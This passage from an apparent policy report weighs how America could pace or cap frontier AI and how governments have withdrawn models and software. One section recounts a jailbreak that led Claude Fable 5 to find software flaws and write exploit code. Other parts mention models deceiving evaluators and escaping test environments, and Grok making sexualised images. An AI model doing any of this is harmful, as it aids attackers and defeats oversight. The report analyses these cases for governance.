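| Half | 8 to 1 | 9.75 months | 3.25 months |
| A quarter | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | None |

American laboratories could give up half their compute and stay ahead. The estimates in the last column are probably too pessimistic for large cuts, because Chinese developers would have less to learn from American models as they caught up. ChinaTalk likewise expects such limits to shrink the lead a good deal but not eliminate it.

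Tighter chip controls could win back some of the lost lead. Since 19 November, American rules have required a licence to supply chips to overseas data centres that rent more than a small amount of computing power to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provide about a third of the compute China can use for its most advanced models. By the formula above, cutting China off from all of these chips would add only about two months to the American lead, not the six in the title. Both figures depend on the Commerce Department enforcing the rule.

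A limit on automated research would work differently, because it would slow the pace of progress. METR's figures suggest that Anthropic would advance at about 60% of its present speed without AI's help. If the whole American frontier slowed that much, then:

months until the lead is gone = lead ÷ (Chinese pace − American pace)

If American companies slowed to 60% of today's pace and Chinese developers stayed at 100%, the Chinese developers would close a seven-month lead in 7 ÷ 0.4, or 17.5 months. If the loss of new American models slowed them to 80%, they would need 35 months, and at 60% they would never catch up. But if they automated their own research while American companies held back, and reached 140%, they would catch up in less than nine months. The case for a unilateral slowdown is therefore weakest when AI can already speed up AI research.

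A fixed ceiling is harder to defend than a slower pace. Once American companies stopped at the ceiling, Chinese developers could use everything those companies had published to reach it. They would probably slow down after that, with nobody to follow, but even slow progress would eventually take them past it. A country with a lead can afford to wait for a while, but it cannot hold a permanent cap alone and also stay ahead.

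### If America delays releases

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, laboratories can keep building models but must hold new ones longer for safety tests. Suppose an American company finishes a model on 1 January and releases it on 1 March, and a Chinese company matches it on 1 October. The American lead is seven months by release date and nine by completion date. If a new law postpones the American release by six months, to 1 September, the effect on the lead depends on how much the Chinese company needed the American model.

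| Effect on the Chinese company | It matches the model on | Lead by release date | Lead by completion date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months' delay | 1 April next year | 7 months | 15 months |
| Three months' delay | 1 January next year | 4 months | 12 months |
| No delay | 1 October | 1 month | 9 months |

If the Chinese company depends fully on the released model, the gap between publicly available products stays the same and the gap between the laboratories widens. Even if it doesn't depend on the model at all, the American laboratory keeps its nine-month lead, because only the release date has changed. The country risks only its lead in the products that people can use.

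The argument has limits. If drafting saves China 6.5 months in total, a delay cannot set it back by more than that, so postponing releases by a full year would cut the public lead from seven months to 1.5. A delay also gains little if safeguards have already ended most distillation, although ending distillation should itself widen the gap. And the argument fails if Chinese spies steal the weights during the delay, before the public has the model.

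Such delays would give testers more time before a model's public release. But ChinaTalk does not count them as pacing, because companies keep developing more capable models internally.

### Staying ahead as a condition

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead. If they slow down by more, he argues, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead, which he considers a grave danger. He therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible through controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and action against distillation (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). By the estimates above, democracies could slow down by about seven to nine months, or perhaps 13 if distillation ended.

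One objection to getting ahead before slowing down is that it is itself a race. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the country would have to be before it could slow down. None of them had a clear answer. One way to widen the lead is to speed up American AI development, including through recursive self-improvement, which is what pacing is meant to restrain. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulation.

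Trump's remarks in September fit that fear. He said that the United States led by at least a year and perhaps two, far more than Epoch AI measures, and gave the lead as a reason not to slow down. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, and how China would react if America gained an overwhelming one. Stating the required lead in months would at least let people check whether Amodei's condition had been met, because a government can otherwise always say that the lead is too small.

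### What a joint limit would offer each side

An agreement with China would let American companies slow down without giving up their position, but its terms would matter. A common ceiling would favour China, because its developers could catch up while American ones waited. If both countries slowed by the same proportion, China would stay behind. China might still accept that if it feared that AI-driven research, backed by 16 times the compute, would otherwise put the United States out of reach. It would probably also ask for relief from the chip controls, which Amodei wants to keep.

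China's public response to Amodei was hostile. A foreign ministry spokesperson warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and an editorial in the state-run Global Times used the phrase "Cold War playbook". China Daily, another state newspaper, suggested that the American companies wanted to slow China's advance. But it also called for cooperation on risks that neither country can manage alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

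An official Chinese safety framework recognises many of the same dangers, including recursive self-improvement, models that deceive their evaluators and models that break out of test environments. But the framework is guidance and gives no outside evaluator a right to follow a training run, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

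When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits. Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the governments had not settled which incidents would justify using the channel or what they would tell each other. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that people should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

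None of these steps limits capability, and a joint cap looks unlikely while Trump rejects any slowdown. A shared delay before release might be easier to negotiate because China already has a system for imposing one. Its companies must submit test results before they offer a model to the public, mostly to show that the model complies with political censorship. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls that companies held models back for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote the first rules. He thinks Beijing could use the same system against models that are dangerously good at hacking.

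## Government orders to withdraw an AI model

No government has yet taken an AI model off the market for exceeding a capability cap. Several have cut off access to models for other reasons, and those orders are the closest precedents for enforcing a cap. The US Commerce Department issued the largest in June 2026. It formally concerned only foreigners, but it took two new Anthropic models offline for everyone.

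### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was open only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend software against attack. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

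Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the right prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On the Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly phoned the Trump administration about the problem, as ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* recounts.

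At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From that moment the company needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national, whether abroad, in the United States or on its own staff. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not.

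Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a user is but doesn't reveal their citizenship, and a single business account may serve employees from a dozen countries. The company therefore switched both models off for all customers within hours and left its older models running. This was apparently the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

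### Why the government used export law

The restriction was based on nationality because it came from export law. Under that law's "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that the Biden administration had exempted most emerging technologies from this rule because of its effect on American business. Lutnick's letter made no such exemption.

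The letter was an "is informed" notice, a private message telling one company that it needs a licence. Such notices take effect immediately and require no public consultation. The law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for the letter in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, a power it had apparently never used before. The second is a regulation on items that carry an "unacceptable risk" of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

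Neither ground is likely to cover a chatbot. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things the government might have been controlling: the model weights, particular outputs, and access to the running model. Export law fits the weights best, but customers never receive them, so such a control would mainly have shut out Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some who could have fixed the fault. Particular outputs, such as working attack code, might count as controlled technology, but most answers would not. As for access, the department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

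Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls within weeks, which probably left the court with little to decide. The next company to receive such a letter will therefore face the same uncertainty about the department's authority.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, claimed that the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the fault or pull the model, and the company refused. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in its response (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest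 AI models*).

Anthropic gave a very different account on the evening of the order, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration attack. According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, a cybersecurity researcher who had reviewed the findings said that Amazon's team had asked "questions normal defenders would ask AI".

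If Anthropic's tests are right, attackers could still get the same help elsewhere after Fable 5 was withdrawn, including from Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that an order to Anthropic could not affect. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that result, but the government has published no tests of its own that contradict it.

Officials had one good reason to worry about even a minor jailbreak. Only the safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, so a small gap in them might have been the first sign of a larger one. The company's answer depends on the difference between a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one behaviour, and a universal one, which unlocks a whole class of behaviours. Testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak.

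Anthropic also says that no developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks. A rule that made a narrow jailbreak sufficient grounds for withdrawal would therefore stop almost every frontier release. Somebody has to decide how severe a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawal, and in June no agreed scale existed. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score close to zero for added ability.

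### The return of the models

Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June. Organisations on an approved list could use Mythos 5 again, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but the restrictions on Fable 5 remained. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. It does so more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

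According to Anthropic, the government's own testing centre, CAISI, examined the safeguards from before and after this repair and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is awkward for the government because Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, cited CAISI as the body that assesses such risks when he explained the order to a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026).

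Lutnick based his decision to lift the controls on commitments from Anthropic, which Baran (2026) lists in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic promised to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change.

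Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gokkoyun (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). No statute requires such approval, and Trump's June scheme for sharing models with the government up to 30 days before release is voluntary. But Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay outside the scheme. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI limited its own new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. In October the Pentagon official Emil Michael still described export controls as a way to restrain AI labs (Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). The order probably had more influence as a threat to other developers than it did in the 18 days it was in force.

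### Objections to the process

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). They asked whether unrestricted models had the same ability, whether officials had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and what the company had to do to get the controls lifted. They also asked whether the department had followed the public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. Kessler later confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and said the law did not require such a review.

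More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked for the restrictions to end because defenders had also lost access to the models. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* says foreign customers could reasonably doubt American suppliers after the episode. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such volatile policy undermines AI governance worldwide.

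William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, describes a dilemma that predates AI in *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. He recalls that strict controls on night-vision equipment, satellites and encryption encouraged buyers to switch to foreign alternatives and other countries to develop them. Loose controls, in his account, let dangerous technology reach rivals, and he doubts that a technical fix ever lasts. The only clear answer he offers is to innovate faster, which runs roughly counter to capping AI capability.

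The best defence of the order is its speed, because a government that believes foreign spies are about to obtain a hacking tool cannot spend a year writing rules. A law could keep that speed by allowing emergency orders, and still require officials to show their evidence to an independent body within a week or two. Amodei had himself called for a blocking power with safeguards days before the order.

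### The European power to recall a model

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026, although providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with their duties.

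A case would normally pass through several steps:

1. A panel of independent scientists warns the Commission about a model, or the Commission becomes concerned for another reason.
2. The Commission asks the provider for documents and information.
3. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union, the Commission evaluates the model itself or appoints experts to do so. It can demand access to the model and even to its source code.
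4. The Commission's AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case.
5. Otherwise the Commission requests a measure, which can go as far as a recall.

A provider that ignores the request can be fined under the Act up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings with the provider and hear its response. The provider can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

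The Act is less clear about the standard of proof than about the steps. The Commission can order measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Act does not repeat that condition for a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a recall, since it is the harsher measure, but no court has considered the point because the Commission does not appear to have used the power against any model.

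The procedure would have met most of the objections to the American order. The Commission would have had to gather evidence, and Anthropic could have offered its new classifier as a binding commitment without taking Fable 5 offline. But the case could easily have lasted months, and if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks believed, attackers could have used it throughout. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as getting it returned, taken out of service or disabled, and the Commission could not do this for an open-weight model.

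### Italy's blocks on ChatGPT and DeepSeek

European regulators had already blocked chatbots under an older law, the EU's data protection law. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for using personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. The data protection law requires companies to be able to show that they comply, so the burden of proof fell mostly on OpenAI.

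OpenAI blocked Italian users. The Garante then published conditions, and the service returned on 28 April with clearer privacy information, a form for objecting to the use of one's data in training, and an age question. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company said it would appeal.

People got around the block quickly. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, and interest in tools for bypassing internet blocks rose.

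DeepSeek was less cooperative. On 28 January 2025, days after its R1 model became famous, the Garante asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called the answer completely insufficient and on 30 January ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but R1's weights were public, so anyone in Italy could still download them and run the model without sending data to China. The order addressed the privacy problem, which is reasonable for a data protection authority, but a similar order would be useless for enforcing a capability cap because it would leave the model's abilities as available as before.

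### Blocks on Grok

Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed a day later. Malaysia's regulator had already sent two notices and received a reply that relied mainly on users reporting abuse. The Philippines blocked Grok soon after.

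All three countries restored access by early February, after X promised or introduced new restrictions. While the blocks were in place, users could get around them with a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country. Britain's media regulator, California's attorney general and the European Commission opened investigations without blocking the service.

These governments could identify victims, whereas the Commerce Department acted on a forecast. That made their cases for a block much easier to judge, but by then people had already created and shared the images. The remedy was also narrower, because xAI could restrict one function and leave the rest of Grok alone. A general-purpose model that is too capable has no single function to remove.

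### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further than any of these authorities and made companies destroy models. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had turned on face recognition by default for most users while implying that they had a choice. It also alleged that the company had used millions of faces from users' photographs to develop face recognition for business customers. Everalbum had 90 days to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with those images, and had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

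The FTC reached a similar settlement in 2022 with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected children's data without their parents' consent. To win in court, the FTC would have had to prove that a company had deceived people, treated them unfairly, or broken a specific rule such as the one on children's data. Both companies settled, so no judge ruled on whether the FTC could force them to delete their models.

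Such orders would be harder to apply to a frontier model. Unlawful data might make up a tiny fraction of its training text, and a court could find it disproportionate to destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A breach of a cap would be a simpler ground for deletion, because the model itself would be unlawful. It would still be difficult to check that the company had deleted it. The FTC relied largely on a sworn statement, and a company with a forbidden frontier model would have far more reason to keep a copy than a photo-storage firm did.

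### What the orders reached

| Case | Trigger | Who had to prove what | Time to action | Reach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A reported jailbreak | Officials had to find an "unacceptable risk"; Anthropic then had to win the models back | About a day after the reported phone call | All customers | Back after 18 days, with a new classifier |
| ChatGPT in Italy | A data leak and privacy concerns | OpenAI had to show that it complied | 10 days after the leak | Users in Italy who did not bypass the block | Back after four weeks, with changes |
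| DeepSeek in Italy | Inadequate answers about data | DeepSeek had to show that it complied | Two days after the questions | New downloads of the app | No quick repair |
| Grok in South-East Asia | Sexualised images | The operator had to prevent illegal content | About two weeks after the surge | Users in each country who did not bypass the block | Back within weeks, after promises |
| Everalbum | Deceptive use of photographs | The FTC had to prove deception, but the company settled | More than three years after the practice began | Every copy the company held | Permanent deletion |

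Wherever the company ran the model on its own servers and cooperated, the authorities could cut off access within hours or days. The quickest actions followed the least procedure, and they ended soon because the company could change something and ask to return. But a model withdrawn for exceeding a capability cap would have to stay offline until the government raised the limit, perhaps for years, and the company would have a strong reason to fight the order in court.

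Only the FTC's orders applied to model weights, and they involved small models, each held by a single company. Anthropic kept the weights of both its models throughout June. A developer that deletes a model also still knows how to build one. Everalbum could lawfully have trained a new face recognition system on photographs it had permission to use, and Anthropic's engineers knew how they had built Fable 5 whether or not customers could use it.

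None of the orders stopped a company from training its next model, and by November Anthropic was selling the stronger Fable 5.2. To enforce a cap, an authority would have to forbid internal use, secure or destroy the weights, block further training runs, and have inspectors check all of this. Even the European power is poorly suited to this, because the AI Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the market. The American order restricted internal use only for foreigners, so it would have allowed Anthropic's American employees to keep using both models to help build their successors.

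## Earlier attempts to stop software already in circulation

The June 2026 order took effect within hours because Anthropic could switch off its own servers. Since the early 1990s, governments have also tried to stop software that anyone could copy, with much less success.

### Strong encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 1991 American law classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. Officials feared that foreign governments, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide their messages from American intelligence.

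In June 1991 someone posted a free encryption program called PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) to Usenet, an international network of discussion groups. Its author, the software engineer Philip Zimmermann, denied putting it online. His lawyer said he "gave it to friends" to pass around and never intentionally exported it, according to The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*. Prosecutors investigated for three years. Zimmermann risked up to 51 months in prison, Charles Arthur reported in The Independent. The government closed the case in January 1996 without giving a reason. By then people all over the world had the program, and convicting Zimmermann would not have retrieved their copies.

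The same export rules worked better against companies. Netscape sold a web browser with 128-bit keys in the United States but had to weaken the export version to 40 bits. It complied because it had a headquarters, revenue and customers to lose. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher found one in eight days by trying values on about 120 workstations. A 128-bit key would have taken him 2⁸⁸ times as long.

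Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish its source code, the version of a program that people write and read. The rules restricted source code on a floppy disk but not the same code printed on paper. Officials could refuse a licence on broad national security grounds, and no court could review their decision.

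In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations, so the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so the ruling left no binding precedent. Before the rehearing, the government relaxed the rules, and the appeal ended in April 2000, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Bernstein had largely won, because the new rules let anyone publish encryption source code online after notifying the government.

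### Files for 3D-printed guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation, began posting files for gun parts in 2012. In May 2013 it released files for the Liberator, a 3D-printable, single-shot plastic pistol. Within days, the State Department told it to remove the files, arguing that posting them online was an unlicensed export of weapons data. Defense Distributed obeyed, but people had already downloaded them hundreds of thousands of times, and sites such as The Pirate Bay continued to offer them. The organisation had to ask the government for permission to repost its files. The government took nearly two years to answer and refused permission for most of them.

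In 2016 a federal appeals court declined to suspend the rules while Defense Distributed's lawsuit went on. Judge Eugene Davis (2016) reasoned in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* that if the court wrongly kept the ban, the organisation would lose its right to publish for a time, but if it wrongly lifted the ban, any new files would stay online "essentially forever". Judge Edith Jones dissented, pointing out that the department had never before used such controls against files on the internet in the almost forty years they had existed.

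The federal government settled with Defense Distributed in 2018 and agreed to let it publish its gun files. New Jersey then made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state without a gun manufacturer's licence. Defense Distributed has been publishing again since 2020, but screens out unlicensed people in New Jersey and anyone abroad. The state can therefore influence who receives files from this organisation, but it cannot control copies held elsewhere.

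In February 2026 another appeals court upheld the dismissal of Defense Distributed's challenge to the New Jersey law. The organisation asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). The Court has not yet decided whether to hear it.

### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash hides where cryptocurrency came from. Transactions on the Ethereum network are public, so anyone can normally follow a payment from one address to the next. A Tornado Cash user deposits a fixed amount in a shared pool, keeps a secret code, and later uses it to withdraw the same amount to a new address. If 500 people have each deposited one ether, an observer can see a withdrawal but not which of the 500 made it. The pools are smart contracts, programs that run on the network's many computers. In 2020 the developers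 permanently gave up their power to change or stop them.

In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, alleging that criminals, including North Korean hackers, used it to launder money. The sanctions prohibited Americans from any dealings with it and covered its website and a list of addresses, as Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024) explains. The Treasury did not have to prove its case in court first, and people who objected had to sue.

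Companies reacted at once. GitHub, a code-sharing site, removed the project, and Circle, which issues a digital dollar, froze its coins at the listed addresses. The analysis company Chainalysis found that the money flowing into Tornado Cash fell by 68% in the next 30 days. Use later partly recovered because the contracts had kept running. Many of those who left were probably law-abiding people who wanted privacy, since North Korean hackers were already breaking American law and had little reason to fear breaking another.

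Six Tornado Cash users sued over the Treasury's sanctions, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the department. The law lets the Treasury block "property", but nobody can own the unchangeable smart contracts or stop others from using them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024). The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. According to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, the ruling might not protect a service whose operators keep some control. A developer could therefore be in a stronger legal position after making its software impossible to stop. Congress could remove this perverse incentive by rewriting the law, but the existing contracts would still run.

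### Kaspersky

The Commerce Department had more success with the Russian company Kaspersky, whose antivirus software needs constant updates to recognise new threats. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security found in its *Final Determination* (2024) that Russia could compel the company to spy on American customers, plant malicious software or withhold updates. The legal standard was an "undue or unacceptable" risk to national security, so the bureau did not have to show that Kaspersky had done any of this.

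The process took almost three years. The Justice Department asked for a review in August 2021, and Kaspersky received a provisional decision in October 2023. The company disputed it and proposed safeguards, which the bureau judged inadequate. The final decision, in June 2024, banned new sales from 20 July and updates from 29 September.

People who already had Kaspersky's software could keep using it without penalty, but at their own risk, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024). Without updates, the product would soon become much less useful. Kaspersky left the American market and arranged for its customers there, about a million according to SecurityWeek, to switch automatically to UltraAV, another company's antivirus program. Some were alarmed to find unfamiliar software on their computers. The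 switch came closer to a true recall than anything the authorities achieved against PGP, the gun files or Tornado Cash, and it was possible because Kaspersky still had access to its customers' computers.

Google also removed Kaspersky's apps from its store, and did so worldwide, although the American ban had no legal force abroad, as Kaspersky complained.

Even so, Infosecurity Magazine's *US Organizations Still Using Kaspersky Products Despite Ban* reported that 40% of the American organisations that the security company Bitsight had seen using Kaspersky products still appeared to use them almost three months after the ban took effect. These included 19 government bodies. Kaspersky disputed the figures, SC Magazine UK reported. Bitsight counted connections to Kaspersky's update servers, so its count may include forgotten programs that still contact the servers but receive nothing.

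### What users still needed

| Case | Trigger | Who had to prove what | Time to action | Reach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGP | Fear that foreign targets would hide their messages | Prosecutors had to prove an illegal export | About two years from release to investigation | No copies | Case dropped; rules relaxed in 2000 |
| Gun files | Release of the Liberator | The publisher had to obtain approval | Days | The publisher's own site | Still in court |
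| Tornado Cash | Alleged money laundering | The Treasury could act first; users had to sue | About three years after launch | The website and companies around the code | Sanctions lifted after 31 months |
| Kaspersky | Fear of Russian interference | The department had to find an unacceptable risk | Almost three years after referral | Legal sales and updates, and most observed users | Company left the US market |

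The success of these attempts depended less on how quickly the government acted than on what users still needed from others once they had the software. The State Department acted against the Liberator files within days and the Commerce Department took years to act against Kaspersky, but the slower action removed far more software from use. A PGP user needed only a computer, and someone with the Liberator files needed a 3D printer and plastic. Kaspersky's customers, however, relied on the company for updates. Tornado Cash fell between these cases. Its contracts ran without an operator, but most users reached them through a website and eventually wanted to spend their money at businesses that obey sanctions.

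A government can restrict software that depends on hosts, payment companies, app stores or update servers by putting pressure on a company it can identify. A hosted AI model is even easier to cut off than antivirus software because it depends on its developer for every answer. Downloaded weights are much more like PGP because they need no updates and no payments to the developer.

### Would free-speech law protect model weights?

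If Congress banned publishing the weights of models above a capability limit, developers would probably challenge the ban under the First Amendment. No appeals court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech, but both sides could draw arguments from earlier cases on computer code.

The government would rely on *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a February 2026 ruling against Defense Distributed. Judge Cheryl Krause (2026) held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, and that courts must consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what the code communicates, if anything. The case for protecting model weights looks weak under that test, because nobody can read them as text and most people download them only to run the model. Krause compared code to navigation charts, which convey information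 but which courts treat as tools.

Developers could answer that researchers publish weights so that others can check and build on their work, and that some researchers study the weights directly to learn how a model reasons. Fletcher rejected the view that "one drop" of direct functionality removes all protection. In 2001 the Second Circuit, another appeals court, presumed that the First Amendment covers even object code, the machine-readable form of a program, when programmers use it to communicate with one another, though they rarely read it. Defense Distributed (2026) argues in its Supreme Court petition that the appeals courts now disagree about when code is covered. A ruling in its favour could help AI developers, but they would still have to show that weights communicate something.

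Governments can restrict even speech that the First Amendment covers if their reasons are good enough. The Second Circuit upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs because the ban concerned what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. A limit on publishing model weights could survive for the same reason, especially if developers remained free to explain their methods. MIRI's proposed restrictions on algorithm research would be much harder to defend. Fletcher wrote that efforts to stop the flow of scientific ideas would appear to strike "deep into the heartland of the First Amendment".

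If weights count as speech, a system requiring official approval before publication would need short, fixed deadlines and prompt review by a judge, both of which the encryption rules lacked. A government can sometimes justify stopping publication on national security grounds alone, but it must show that the damage would be direct, immediate and irreparable. A forecast of what people might do with a model would rarely meet that standard. However, Davis's reasoning would help the government early in a lawsuit, because a court that let a developer publish during the case could not undo the release if the developer later lost.

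Courts would therefore probably accept a narrow ban on releasing the most dangerous models more readily than an open-ended power to refuse permission. A limit on training would be legally safer still, because it would apply before there was anything to publish.

### Where the comparison breaks down

PGP fitted on a floppy disk and ran on an ordinary home computer. The largest open-weight models need data-centre chips, so governments can put pressure on the companies that own those chips, which they could not do with PGP.

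That advantage may be brief, because developers keep releasing new models that fit on a home computer and come closer to the abilities of the large ones. If a cap also stopped these releases, the hardware barrier would last longer, because the original large models would still need far more memory than a home computer has, even after users compressed them.

Unlike a Liberator file from 2013, which still produces the same gun, a model that is good at hacking becomes less dangerous as defenders fix the flaws it can find. Delaying the model's spread by even a few months can therefore help.

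Officials once feared strong encryption, and online banking and shopping now depend on it. Opponents of caps can fairly cite this history, but it is weak evidence that releasing dangerous AI models would turn out equally well. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, while a capable AI model can also help its user attack others.

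## Recalls and withdrawals of medicines, aircraft and cars

Governments rarely try to stop software, but regulators and manufacturers often withdraw physical products. In 2025 manufacturers filed 997 safety recalls in the United States, covering about 31 million vehicles, tyres, child seats and other parts, according to the *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the country's car safety regulator. Companies started 874 of these recalls without NHTSA's influence. NHTSA influenced the other 123, which covered half of the recalled units.

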